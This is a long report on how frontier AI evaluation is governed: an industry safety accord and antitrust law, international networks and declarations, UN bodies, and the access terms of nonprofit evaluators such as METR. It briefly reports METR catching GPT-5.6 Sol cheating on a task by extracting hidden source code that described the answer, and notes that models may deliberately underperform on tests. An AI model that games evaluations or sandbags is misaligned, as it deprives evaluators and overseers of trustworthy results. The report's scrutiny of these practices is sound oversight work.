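The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei described it as only "a start", whereas Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility for safety. The accord could still improve practice at a company that previously had no outside auditor, but a journalist or rights group could verify the improvement only if the company published something about the audits.

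The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices. These meetings would include Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which are not among SAFA's three founders, but no unions, consumer groups or independent researchers signed the accord. The signatories said it may eventually make sense to turn their measures into law, in which case legislators would start from a text that six companies had already agreed on.

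### Whether antitrust law stands in the way

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and AI companies have called it the main obstacle to coordinating on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits to the pace of AI progress. He writes that some of this coordination is legally difficult and will need government support.

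Hovenkamp, an antitrust scholar, thinks the law treats the two halves of that request very differently. Courts have long tolerated genuine standard-setting. A challenger usually has to show that the group has market power and that its standard limits competition on price or quality. In one leading case, a refrigerator maker failed to overturn a standards body's rejection of its design, because it couldn't show discrimination or plainly unreasonable conduct.

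A bare agreement to innovate less is much riskier. Hovenkamp cites a 1969 case, which ended in a settlement, in which the US government accused carmakers of jointly holding back pollution controls. He argues that competitors who are free to set the pace of innovation together will choose the pace that is most profitable for them.

By this reasoning, SAFA could probably write incident-reporting rules and test methods without an exemption. It would need one, or at least a sympathetic government, to coordinate a slowdown among developers. Hassabis would allow such a slowdown "if deemed necessary". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. A bill from Senators Banks and Schiff would protect only the sharing of information about threats, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by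 OpenAI and Anthropic*.

Companies can also face antitrust liability for taking over a standards body. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association, whose model codes many American local governments adopt, was about to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Makers of steel pipes recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against approval, which failed by 394 votes to 390. A maker of plastic pipes sued one of the steel companies, and in 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that the company's conduct was not immune from antitrust liability.

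An open-source developer that SAFA treated unfairly might be able to bring a similar case. A trade union probably couldn't, because it doesn't compete with the companies or suffer the kind of commercial harm that antitrust law covers. So the threat of lawsuits gives SAFA a reason to treat rival developers fairly, but hardly any reason to listen to workers.

Government supervision would also change the companies' position under antitrust law. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange after the exchange cut off a broker without a hearing, partly because the SEC had no power to review that decision. In 1975 the Court let the exchange fix commission rates because the SEC actively supervised them. When the companies lost the federal supervisor, they also lost this possible protection.

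Austin thinks the accord gives them a partial substitute. Because it approves regular meetings on standards, it "looks a lot like a soft antitrust waiver". But it doesn't change the law, and states and private companies can bring their own antitrust cases. The administration can also change its mind. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, a competition and consumer protection agency, attended the signing and revealed the next morning that his agency had been investigating several signatories for weeks. Trump had earlier threatened companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow AI down. Austin concludes that officials can now approve the coordination they like and reserve the threat of enforcement for coordination they dislike. Companies therefore have good reason to avoid any standard that would noticeably delay their models, however strong the safety case.

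### Who should write the rules

Open-source developers fear that SAFA will become a barrier to entry. A company that sells access to a closed model can monitor its users and cut off anyone who tries to build a weapon, but a developer that has released a model's weights can do neither. If SAFA required monitoring, every open model would fail, including harmless ones.

The companies could fairly answer that being unable to withdraw a dangerous model is a real risk, not one invented to hurt competitors. SAFA could address both concerns by measuring how much a model helps a determined attacker under its actual release conditions. A weak open model would then pass without any monitoring, while a strong one would pass only if its built-in safeguards survived attempts to remove them.

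Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to who writes them and whose interests they protect. Cohere has an interest in this argument because it competes with SAFA's founders, but so would any company the rules shut out. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes the related point that even if Amodei's concern is genuine, his company is currently ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

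Austin argues mainly on democratic grounds that a handful of executives and officials are deciding in private how much danger everyone else should live with, and that both groups benefit from moving fast. Austin cites a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI development. SAFA's founders could claim some of that support, since they are also proposing standards, but they would first have to show that a body they fund and run is independent.

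The strongest practical argument for SAFA is that without it there may be no oversight. Kahn concedes that FINRA might not be the best model for AI, but thinks it may be "the closest thing we are going to get" under the current administration. He was writing in July about a body with federal oversight, and the current plan is weaker. California and the European Union also already have binding rules for frontier developers, and members of Congress have proposed several more. The argument is stronger as a claim about timing, because a private body could begin testing in months, while Congress may take years to act.

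Hovenkamp defends private standards more generally. He thinks legislation moves too slowly for fast-changing technology and has to satisfy too many interest groups, so a well-designed private or mixed body is more promising. About 600 private standards organisations already work in the United States. The companies also have much of the expertise and computing power that good tests require. But the interest groups that slow legislation include unions and consumer organisations, which have no place in SAFA, so part of its speed would come from leaving them out.

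Private self-regulation can also come before public supervision. The New York Stock Exchange set its own rules for more than a century before Congress put it under the SEC in 1934. Congress acted only in response to the crash of 1929 and the Depression. That precedent is not encouraging for AI, because its own developers warn that it could cause a catastrophe.

Whether SAFA helps overall depends partly on how it affects the chances of legislation. Suppose SAFA would prevent 10 units of harm a year, a binding law would prevent 40, and Congress would pass the law in three years if SAFA didn't exist. If SAFA doesn't delay the law, it prevents 30 units of harm over those three years. If legislators wait a fourth year because the industry seems to be handling the problem, SAFA prevents 40 units over the four years, but the public loses the 40 that the law would have prevented in the fourth. The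 net gain is then zero, and any longer delay leaves the public worse off.

SAFA could also help Congress pass legislation sooner by giving it tests that already work. Amodei, one of SAFA's founders, is still asking for a law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), written two months after the accord was announced, proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies, and would limit how fast AI systems improve. But Zuckerberg and Huang, who had opposed even a supervised standards body, can point to the accord as evidence that no such law is necessary.

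## Networks, summits and declarations between governments

Governments also discuss model testing with one another, in groups that range from a network of ten members to the whole United Nations. None of these groups has made a binding rule on how to test a frontier model, but national testing institutes may follow their guidance and later laws may refer to it. Most admit only governments as members, so civil society organisations usually attend as guests.

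### The network of testing institutes

On 21 November 2024, government bodies that test AI models met in San Francisco to launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The founding statement, ISED's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The members also promised to involve countries at every level of development. Kenya is the only African member, and neither China nor India belongs.

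After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents this as a return to long-term priorities. MLex's headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025), drew attention to the missing word. The new name fairly describes what the institutes do, but it gives rights groups less basis than "safety" did for asking which harms matter, because "measurement" implies that somebody has already chosen what to measure.

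The network's members decide whom to consult. In San Diego they talked to researchers and industry, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which mentions no civil society groups. Civil society organisations and industry leaders attended the next technical meeting, in Seoul in July 2026. By then the network was completing its first guidance on good practice, so any group that first met the members there was too late to change it.

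The guidance is for third-party evaluators, many of which are nonprofits. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it covers how to define the purpose of a test, choose benchmarks, keep settings and scoring comparable, draw out a model's full ability and keep logs. It doesn't list the dangers to test for or set a pass mark. It builds on a NIST guide, and NIST usually asks the public to comment on its drafts, so a civil society group may have had more influence on the international text by commenting to NIST than by travelling to Seoul.

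Members agreed in San Diego that evaluators should report their methods fully enough for others to repeat the test, and should make the main findings understandable to non-specialists. These principles would help outsiders. The members left other questions open, including whether every evaluation needs a *risk model*, a theory of how the measured ability could lead to real-world harm. A trade union would probably want one, because a score on a reasoning benchmark doesn't show how a model might harm workers.

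Members have since published their own views on some of these questions. France's institute advises evaluators with little time or money to first ask what decision a test will inform, for whom, and which results would change it. This is sensible advice, but most tests are likely to inform the decisions of ministries or developers, because they commission most of them. A consumer group with a different decision to make, such as whether to warn people about a product, would have to find its own evaluator.

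### Three joint tests

The network has run three joint tests, in which several institutes test the same models and compare how they did it.

| Published | Leaders | Subject | Main lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | One open-weight model's academic knowledge, invented facts and use of several languages | Small differences in method can change the results |
| 2025 | Singapore and Japan | Two open-weight models' safeguards in ten languages | Safeguards and automatic grading both vary by language |
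| July 2025 | Singapore, UK and Japan | Agents: leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks | How to run such tests, more than how the models scored |

The first test used Meta's Llama 3.1, and what the network learned about testing methods led it to write guidance later on settings and scoring. If two institutes get different scores for the same model, its developer can quote the lower estimate of danger.

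Singapore and Japan announced the second test in February 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Singapore and Japan released joint testing report for large language model safety*. Japan AISI lists the fuller report that followed. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts into languages including Kiswahili, Telugu, Farsi and Malay. The prompts covered five areas, including violent crime, privacy and attempts to bypass safeguards. People then checked the grades given by another AI model and sometimes disagreed with them. Literal translations sometimes lost the cultural meaning that made a request harmful.

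The test exposed problems with the method better than it ranked languages. If the prompts were spread evenly, each language had about 120 per area. A model might give unsafe answers to 10% of them in French and 14% in Telugu, but if it were equally safe in both languages, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time.

The third test was about *agents*, which the Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes as AI systems that can plan, use tools and carry out tasks. Singapore led the work on leaks and fraud, and the UK led on cyberattacks. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyber evaluations, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* lists nine participants,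 not including the United States, which had helped lead the first test. Smaller groups of members also work together. The Singapore AISI's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026* mentions a joint study with South Korea on whether agents leak data.

The participants in these tests were government institutes and offices. Nonprofits may have helped some of them behind the scenes, and academics wrote many of the public benchmarks used for tasks in the third test, but no outside group had a formal role in choosing the subjects. Anyone with enough computing power can repeat a test on an open-weight model, so a rights group could check the first two tests or add a language the institutes left out.

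### Three possible memberships

Before the network began work, *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) compared three groups that could write international standards for frontier AI. The first is the ten countries and the EU that signed the Seoul Declaration at a summit in May 2024, most of them wealthy democracies. The second is the United States and China, with or without the other Seoul signatories. The third is the membership of SC 42, the ISO and IEC committee on AI, which then had 39 participating and 26 observing countries.

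| Membership | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul signatories | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| US and China, perhaps with the Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| Globally inclusive | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting models |

Responsiveness means keeping up with changes in AI. Fort rates the Seoul group highly because a few like-minded countries can quickly agree and revise their work, whereas ISO normally reviews a standard every five years. The network, which is close to the Seoul group, has been slower than this rating suggests. Its first guidance came about 20 months after its launch, no faster than the quickest ISO standards. The comparison is a little unfair, since the members ran three tests first and settled the principles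 behind the guidance only in San Diego, seven months before it was ready.

#### Legitimacy for whom

For Fort, legitimacy requires that a broad range of stakeholders take part without industry capturing the process, and that the relevant countries endorse the result. The ratings follow endorsement more closely than participation. Fort expects talks between the United States and China to be closed and to mostly exclude civil society, industry and the Global Majority (the countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and elsewhere where most people live). The two powers still score higher than the Seoul signatories, apparently because a standard they both support would spread. Groups left out of the talks, such as a Kenyan consumer group, would have little reason to agree with that rating.

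SC 42's high rating also needs qualifying. Fort warns that industry could capture its members, which should count against their legitimacy as well as their expertise. Frequent abstentions by Global South countries and a shortage of civil society experts also weaken the committee's legitimacy.

#### Does wider membership lower expertise?

SC 42 gets a low rating for expertise because its members are general standards bodies, which deal with everything from screws to software and consult people in their own countries about AI. Fort is surely right that such a body knows less about testing models than a specialist institute does. But this weakness comes from the kind of organisation that represents each country, not the number of countries, so a group of five general standards bodies would have it too.

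Suppose a network of ten specialist institutes admits 30 countries that have no such institute. The share of members with specialist knowledge falls from 100% to 25%, but the network still has ten specialist members. If all 40 members must agree on every line of a test method, the newcomers may well make the method worse, or at least delay it. They would not weaken the technical work if the specialists drafted the method and all 40 members chose which dangers it should cover.

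They may also add to it. The second joint test showed that a committee of English speakers can't tell whether a model's refusals still work in Kiswahili. People who know how fraud works in Nairobi may write better test cases for it than a laboratory in London. Fort partly accepts this division of work, describing the three groups as compatible tracks and suggesting that specialist institutes advise their countries' delegates to SC 42. That would raise the committee's expertise without removing any members.

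Letting the Seoul group set safety thresholds is harder to defend. Fort assigns them to the group because they reflect its members' values and appetite for risk. The members could later submit their standards to SC 42. But a cyberattack or an engineered disease can reach countries that never accepted that level of risk, and those countries would see the threshold only after others had agreed on it. They would be better served if a wide group first decided how much risk is tolerable and a small group then worked out how to measure it.

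### From Bletchley to New Delhi

A series of AI summits has gained participants and focused less on testing over time, roughly the opposite of the network's direction. The first, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, was small and mostly about the dangers of frontier models. The British government listed 40 companies and 46 academic and civil society organisations as participants. Most of the 46 were universities and research institutes. They also included the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, both critics of the industry, but no trade union.

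The British Trades Union Congress, the Open Rights Group and others replied with an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, signed by more than 100 organisations and individuals. They argued that the summit had "marginalised" the communities and workers most affected by AI, and that AI was already harming many people. They objected to the agenda as much as to the guest list. Even an invited union leader would have had no obvious opportunity to raise automated dismissals in a session on biological weapons.

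Six months later in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks and set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. They were to choose these thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments as appropriate. This is the closest any of the summits has come to a standard for evaluation. Each company decides whom it trusts, so a developer can meet the commitment without consulting a rights group.

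The Paris summit of February 2025 was much larger, with over 1,000 participants from more than 100 countries, and the organisers consulted the public and civil society beforehand. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. The statement devoted more space to work, the environment and unequal access than the Bletchley declaration had, and set no test for frontier models.

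The next summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, was the first in the Global South. India organised it around themes such as inclusion, social good and wider access to AI resources, with safe and trusted AI as one theme among several, and held a large public exhibition. The UK AI Security Institute announced that the institutes' network planned to meet there to compare lessons and agree its priorities for the year. The technical discussion of testing was thus assigned to a smaller meeting within a more open event.

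As with the European code of practice, attendance figures say little about influence. At all four summits, only governments could endorse the final declaration.

### The September call for control

By autumn 2026, some governments wanted more than principles. On 21 September, Norway's prime minister and Finland's president launched an appeal with 22 leaders from 20 countries, including the president of the European Commission (President of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). A day later, Stanciuc counted 21 countries and the Commission in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were not among them.

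In the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), leaders ask companies for "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

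The presidents of Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan and the prime minister of Singapore signed the appeal. Few of the signatories' countries have a leading AI developer, and the appeal reflects this. The signatories want stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", and they want countries in every region to have "scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation".

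The second request deserves more attention than it got. A health ministry in a country without a testing institute has to rely on results from the developer or a foreign government. If the foreign government classifies its tests, as the United States now does for cyber capabilities, the ministry can't check whether they covered its own country's language, hospitals or older computers. Sharing a finished report would not solve this, because the country also needs someone who can judge the report and run a further test.

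Only leaders of other countries can sign the appeal. It calls on "society" as well as industry and governments to act, but gives civil society groups no particular role, though some might count as qualified evaluators. It also sets no standard, since the leaders do not define a capability threshold, specify which tests should be mandatory or name anyone to make those decisions.

### The Paris Call

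Seven weeks later, French President Macron hosted a meeting where companies could sign too. In *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that around 50 people joined by video on 9 November, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

Governments have published different lists of who endorsed the declaration. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries, ten companies and four civil society organisations. A day later, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but left out the Japanese company Sakana AI and all four civil society organisations. The declaration was still open to new endorsements, which explains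 the additions but not the omissions.

The four were LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's research organisation; SaferAI, which works on risk management; AI Safety Connect; and Ifri, a French foreign policy institute. All work on AI safety or international affairs. The Canadian list included no union, consumer group or human rights organisation.

Differences between the published versions give outsiders some evidence of how the text was drafted. The Canadian version lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as areas that need urgent results. The Dutch version and the one in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add "verification". This may be the most important word in the sentence for a group that doesn't trust companies' own reports, but nobody has publicly explained who wanted it in or out, or why.

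The text differs more from the September appeal, which called for mandatory testing. Under the Paris Call, developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that has never let outsiders test its models before release could argue that its existing practice is not to. The wording may have been softened to get the companies to sign, since Macron needed their consent and the September leaders did not. But the two groups of governments were also different, and no earlier draft has been made public that would show what the companies asked for.

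Elsewhere in the declaration, all signatories promise "strict compliance", checked by independent third parties, with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. This promise matters only in countries whose authorities have such standards. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak. It contains no common limit on risk, no deadline and no penalty.

Some of the promises could still be useful to civil society. The signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, which might hold test tools and results. A nonprofit could then compare developers without negotiating with each of them. Governments also promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, open to "other relevant stakeholders" as well as employees, so an outside evaluator who found a hidden hazard might be able to use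 them. Nobody has yet said who will run the repository or decide which findings are sensitive. The institutes' network is the obvious candidate, since the declaration mentions it as a way to make methods and results comparable and accessible across regions.

### The United Nations

Most countries have a seat by right in only one of these venues, the UN. In August 2025, the General Assembly created two bodies on non-military AI: a scientific panel and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

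The panel has 40 experts who serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments or employers. The secretary-general proposed them from more than 2,600 candidates, balancing regions and disciplines, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to two. The United States voted against and called the panel an overreach. Nonprofits have no seats, though their researchers could apply. Because the panel draws specialists from around the world, it avoids the problem that Fort saw in SC 42.

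Its job is to summarise research without prescribing policy. It could report that a common test for biological risk misses half of dangerous answers, but it couldn't require anyone to use a better test. It also can't demand access to a model, so it depends on what developers, institutes and independent researchers publish. A civil society group's evidence could therefore reach it in the same way as a company's, if the group can afford to produce research of the same quality.

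The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) called it the first dedicated meeting on AI governance for all UN members, and described the "active involvement of all relevant stakeholders" as equally important. Civil society groups and companies could take part alongside governments, which is more than the September appeal or the institutes' network offers them. But the dialogue is for discussion and can't adopt an evaluation standard. If each of the 193 member states spoke for five minutes, their statements would take about 16 hours, most of a two-day meeting, leaving little time for charities and companies.

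## Nonprofit evaluators and their access to models

A nonprofit without a seat in any of these venues can still affect how governments and companies test models by inventing and publishing a test that others adopt. Developers may report their models' scores on it, and government institutes may copy the method. A rule that calls for "state-of-the-art" evaluations, as the European code of practice does, can cover a test without naming it. Because none of this requires a vote, whoever publishes the first usable test has some of the influence that comes with writing a committee's first draft.

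### From a paper to company evaluations

On 19 March 2025, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published a method for measuring how long a task AI models can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) announced the method, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) gave the details. Kwa, West and colleagues timed skilled people on a set of software tasks and had AI models try the same tasks. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizons of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

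The calculation assumes that success falls smoothly as tasks get longer. If *h* is the time horizon, the chance that a model completes a task that takes a person time *t* is

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)*ᵇ*)

where *b* describes how steeply success falls. If *b* is 1 and the horizon is an hour, the model completes 80% of 15-minute tasks but only a third of two-hour tasks. It is 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person about 36 seconds. An employer who wants to replace staff may care most about the 99% figure. Someone worried about cyberattacks may find even 10% alarming, because an attacker can keep trying. By reporting the 50% figure, METR made a reasonable choice, but other groups might have chosen differently.

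OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists METR's time horizon measure among the outside evaluations that supplemented the company's own tests under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. In November, METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes and judged the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessor. Kwa and colleagues also presented their paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. That December, the UK AI Security Institute reported a similar measure for cyberattack tasks in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

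Neither the AI Act nor California's SB 53, the main laws on frontier models, mentions time horizons, and the uncertainty in METR's estimates gives legislators a reason to hesitate. Its estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ranged from 75 to 350 minutes, a gap equal to more than 15 months of progress if time horizons double every seven months. METR could not have told a regulator whether the model exceeded a three-hour threshold.

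In June 2026, METR (2026) detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Increasing the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR can revise its test in response to such findings, whereas a legislature that had written the 2025 version into law would have to amend the law.

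### What evaluators may see and publish

A nonprofit needs the developer's permission to test a model before its release, so the developer sets the terms.

OpenAI has published extracts from its contracts with outside testers. The testers sign non-disclosure agreements and need OpenAI's written approval to publish. OpenAI's confidential information includes any output from an unreleased model. OpenAI offers all its testers payment that never depends on their results, but some decline it. METR takes no payment from any developer, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though it accepts free use of their models.

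The other terms of access vary considerably across METR's own evaluations. METR got access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", and METR wrote in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that the answers made it more confident that the results were not misleading. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, METR had ten business days to run five tasks chosen to help judge whether the model would greatly speed up AI research (METR, 2026).

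| Evaluation | What METR could use | What the developer could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | The model, its reasoning and OpenAI's written answers | Review and approve it |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The final model, a "railfree" version, raw reasoning and written answers | Review and approve it, through its communications and legal staff |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | The model for ten business days, among other evidence | Review and edit it, with METR agreeing to the final wording |

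Access to a model's raw reasoning can matter more than extra days of testing. A model may deliberately do badly on a test, and OpenAI acknowledges that testers might detect this only by reading the model's reasoning. Ten days is enough to run tasks that METR has already prepared, but it leaves little time to design a new test if the model behaves unexpectedly.

Approval rights don't necessarily change the conclusions. Sato of METR listed what METR had left out of the GPT-5 report, including details of the checklist and longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and said that none of it affected the findings. Readers can't check this claim because they can't see the missing material.

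For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and none had the right to approve the public report. But each company could redact its own non-public information, and could leave the project unannounced at any time before it approved the release of that information. A developer with bad results could therefore have withdrawn without readers knowing that it had taken part.

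#### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-level" access. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four groups that would work inside the company. Their access appears much more restricted than Altman promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the pilot and the choice of groups but thought the pilot fell short of the promise.

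Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, have six weeks to examine a handful of models and selected internal evaluations. OpenAI pays for the computing but not for Transluce's work. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove non-public information from the report, but Transluce can say if the removals significantly affected its conclusions, and it will report which requests for further access OpenAI refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo, which has six people at OpenAI for four months, may also publicly explain the limits of its work.

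Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will send these findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The restriction covers some of the models the public knows least about, because developers use new models internally before releasing them and may never release some.

#### Protection from lawsuits

A group that tests a model without an agreement avoids these restrictions but may break the developer's terms of use, which often forbid getting around safeguards. The developer can close the group's account or sue. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* points out that researchers who look for security flaws in ordinary software have legal protections and reporting systems that evaluators of general-purpose AI lack. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbor", in which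 developers would promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test models in good faith and follow disclosure rules.

Small organisations face a real risk of being sued by the companies they study. In 2023 the social media company X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had published research on hate speech on the platform. A federal judge dismissed the case the following year, but a small group may not be able to afford its legal defence even if it wins.

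#### Whether the developer responds

Access is of limited use if the developer ignores the findings, and most of the serious findings in the Belfer Center study received no specific public response. OpenAI did better with its open-weight gpt-oss models. Before releasing them, it fine-tuned a version to be as dangerous as possible and asked outsiders to review the method. It changed the method in response to their comments, and published which recommendations it had accepted and why it had rejected the others.

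Few official consultations on AI rules have produced a record like this, but OpenAI chose the reviewers, wrote the record and has no obligation to do the same again. Casper and his co-authors at the Belfer Center look to regulators of food, drugs, transport and finance for a more reliable system, with formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the fixes.

### Proposals to require outside assessment

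Legislators could take some of these choices away from developers. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital rights nonprofit, reviewed proposals from companies, states, Congress and the federal government in September 2026. Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* accompanies a second article on what makes such assessment effective, Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*. The proposals take five main forms:

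- independent audits of particular uses of AI
- private verifiers that certify models against set claims or requirements
- one independent or semi-independent testing body
- a government body that approves systems before release
- outside evaluators embedded in AI companies

If developers can pick among competing verifiers, they have a reason to pick a lenient one, and a strict nonprofit may get no work. A single testing body would prevent developers from choosing a lenient verifier, but its effectiveness would depend on who appoints its leaders.

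CDT sets out eight conditions for effective assessment. It warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important ways AI causes harm, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public. For instance, a company could use the certificate from a weak audit as a defence in court. Even a completely independent assessor may use a bad test. CDT notes that evaluators still struggle to build tests that reliably measure what they are meant to, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most.

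CDT cites New York City's 2021 law on AI hiring tools as an example of a rule too narrow to change much. The law requires employers to publish an independent bias audit only if a tool replaces or substantially assists human decisions, and employers largely judge that for themselves. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, found published audits from only 18 of 391 employers. Some of the others may not have used tools covered by the law, but outsiders couldn't tell which.

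### Rules for the evaluators

Evaluators have also begun to write their own rules. Their association, the AI Evaluator Forum, has a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. METR, Transluce and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio were early adopters. The forum's September letter on embedded evaluators asks each developer to give evaluators employee-level access, admit several organisations with different expertise, never make payment depend on the findings, and let evaluators speak directly to its board. Developers could redact findings only for a limited time and for specific reasons, such as security or customers' privacy.

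Transluce's chief executive signed that letter. Less than two months later, Transluce accepted an agreement with OpenAI that lets the company request the removal of any non-public information and forbids publishing results about internal models. Transluce probably could not have got better terms, since OpenAI could have given another evaluator access instead. A shared standard would give evaluators more bargaining power if they all refused to accept weaker terms.

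Bak-Coleman finds several gaps in AEF-1. The checklist covers whether evaluators currently work for the developer or a direct competitor, but not whether they recently did or have a job offer. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors about the previous 48 months. One of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic during an assessment of the company, and the correct answer on the checklist was still "No".

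AEF-1 also forbids the developer under test from controlling the evaluator, but it does not forbid control by the developer's competitors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not prevent the assessment. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but a rule on competitors would be easy to add.

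*Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), by CDT's Miranda Bogen, offers more precise terms, distinguishing low, medium and high independence. On such a scale, an evaluator who needs approval to publish would get a different label from one who does not. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), which Bogen wrote with colleagues from CDT and the Ada Lovelace Institute, examines AI assurance as an emerging field and makes seven recommendations to policymakers.

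The British government has treated outside assessment as an industry to develop. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market, which was worth about £1.01 billion in 2024. It says the market could grow to more than £18.8 billion by 2035, or about 30% a year, if the country removes barriers to adopting AI. Firms that provide independent assessment make up only a small part of this market.

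The roadmap included plans for a consortium to work on a voluntary code of ethics, a description of the skills assessors need, and the information companies should give them. The government launched the consortium in June 2026 with BCS, the professional body for computing, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026). The rules on information could help nonprofits most, because even an ethical assessor can't examine what a company withholds. Professional qualifications could hinder small charities if they can't afford them.

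### Do evaluators soften their findings?

Some of the critics' best evidence comes from METR's report on the four companies, in which METR wrote that its work depends on good relations with developers and that this affected its judgement. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions and avoided obvious comparisons between companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A careful researcher might drop such a claim anyway, but METR listed these decisions among the effects of its relationships with the companies.

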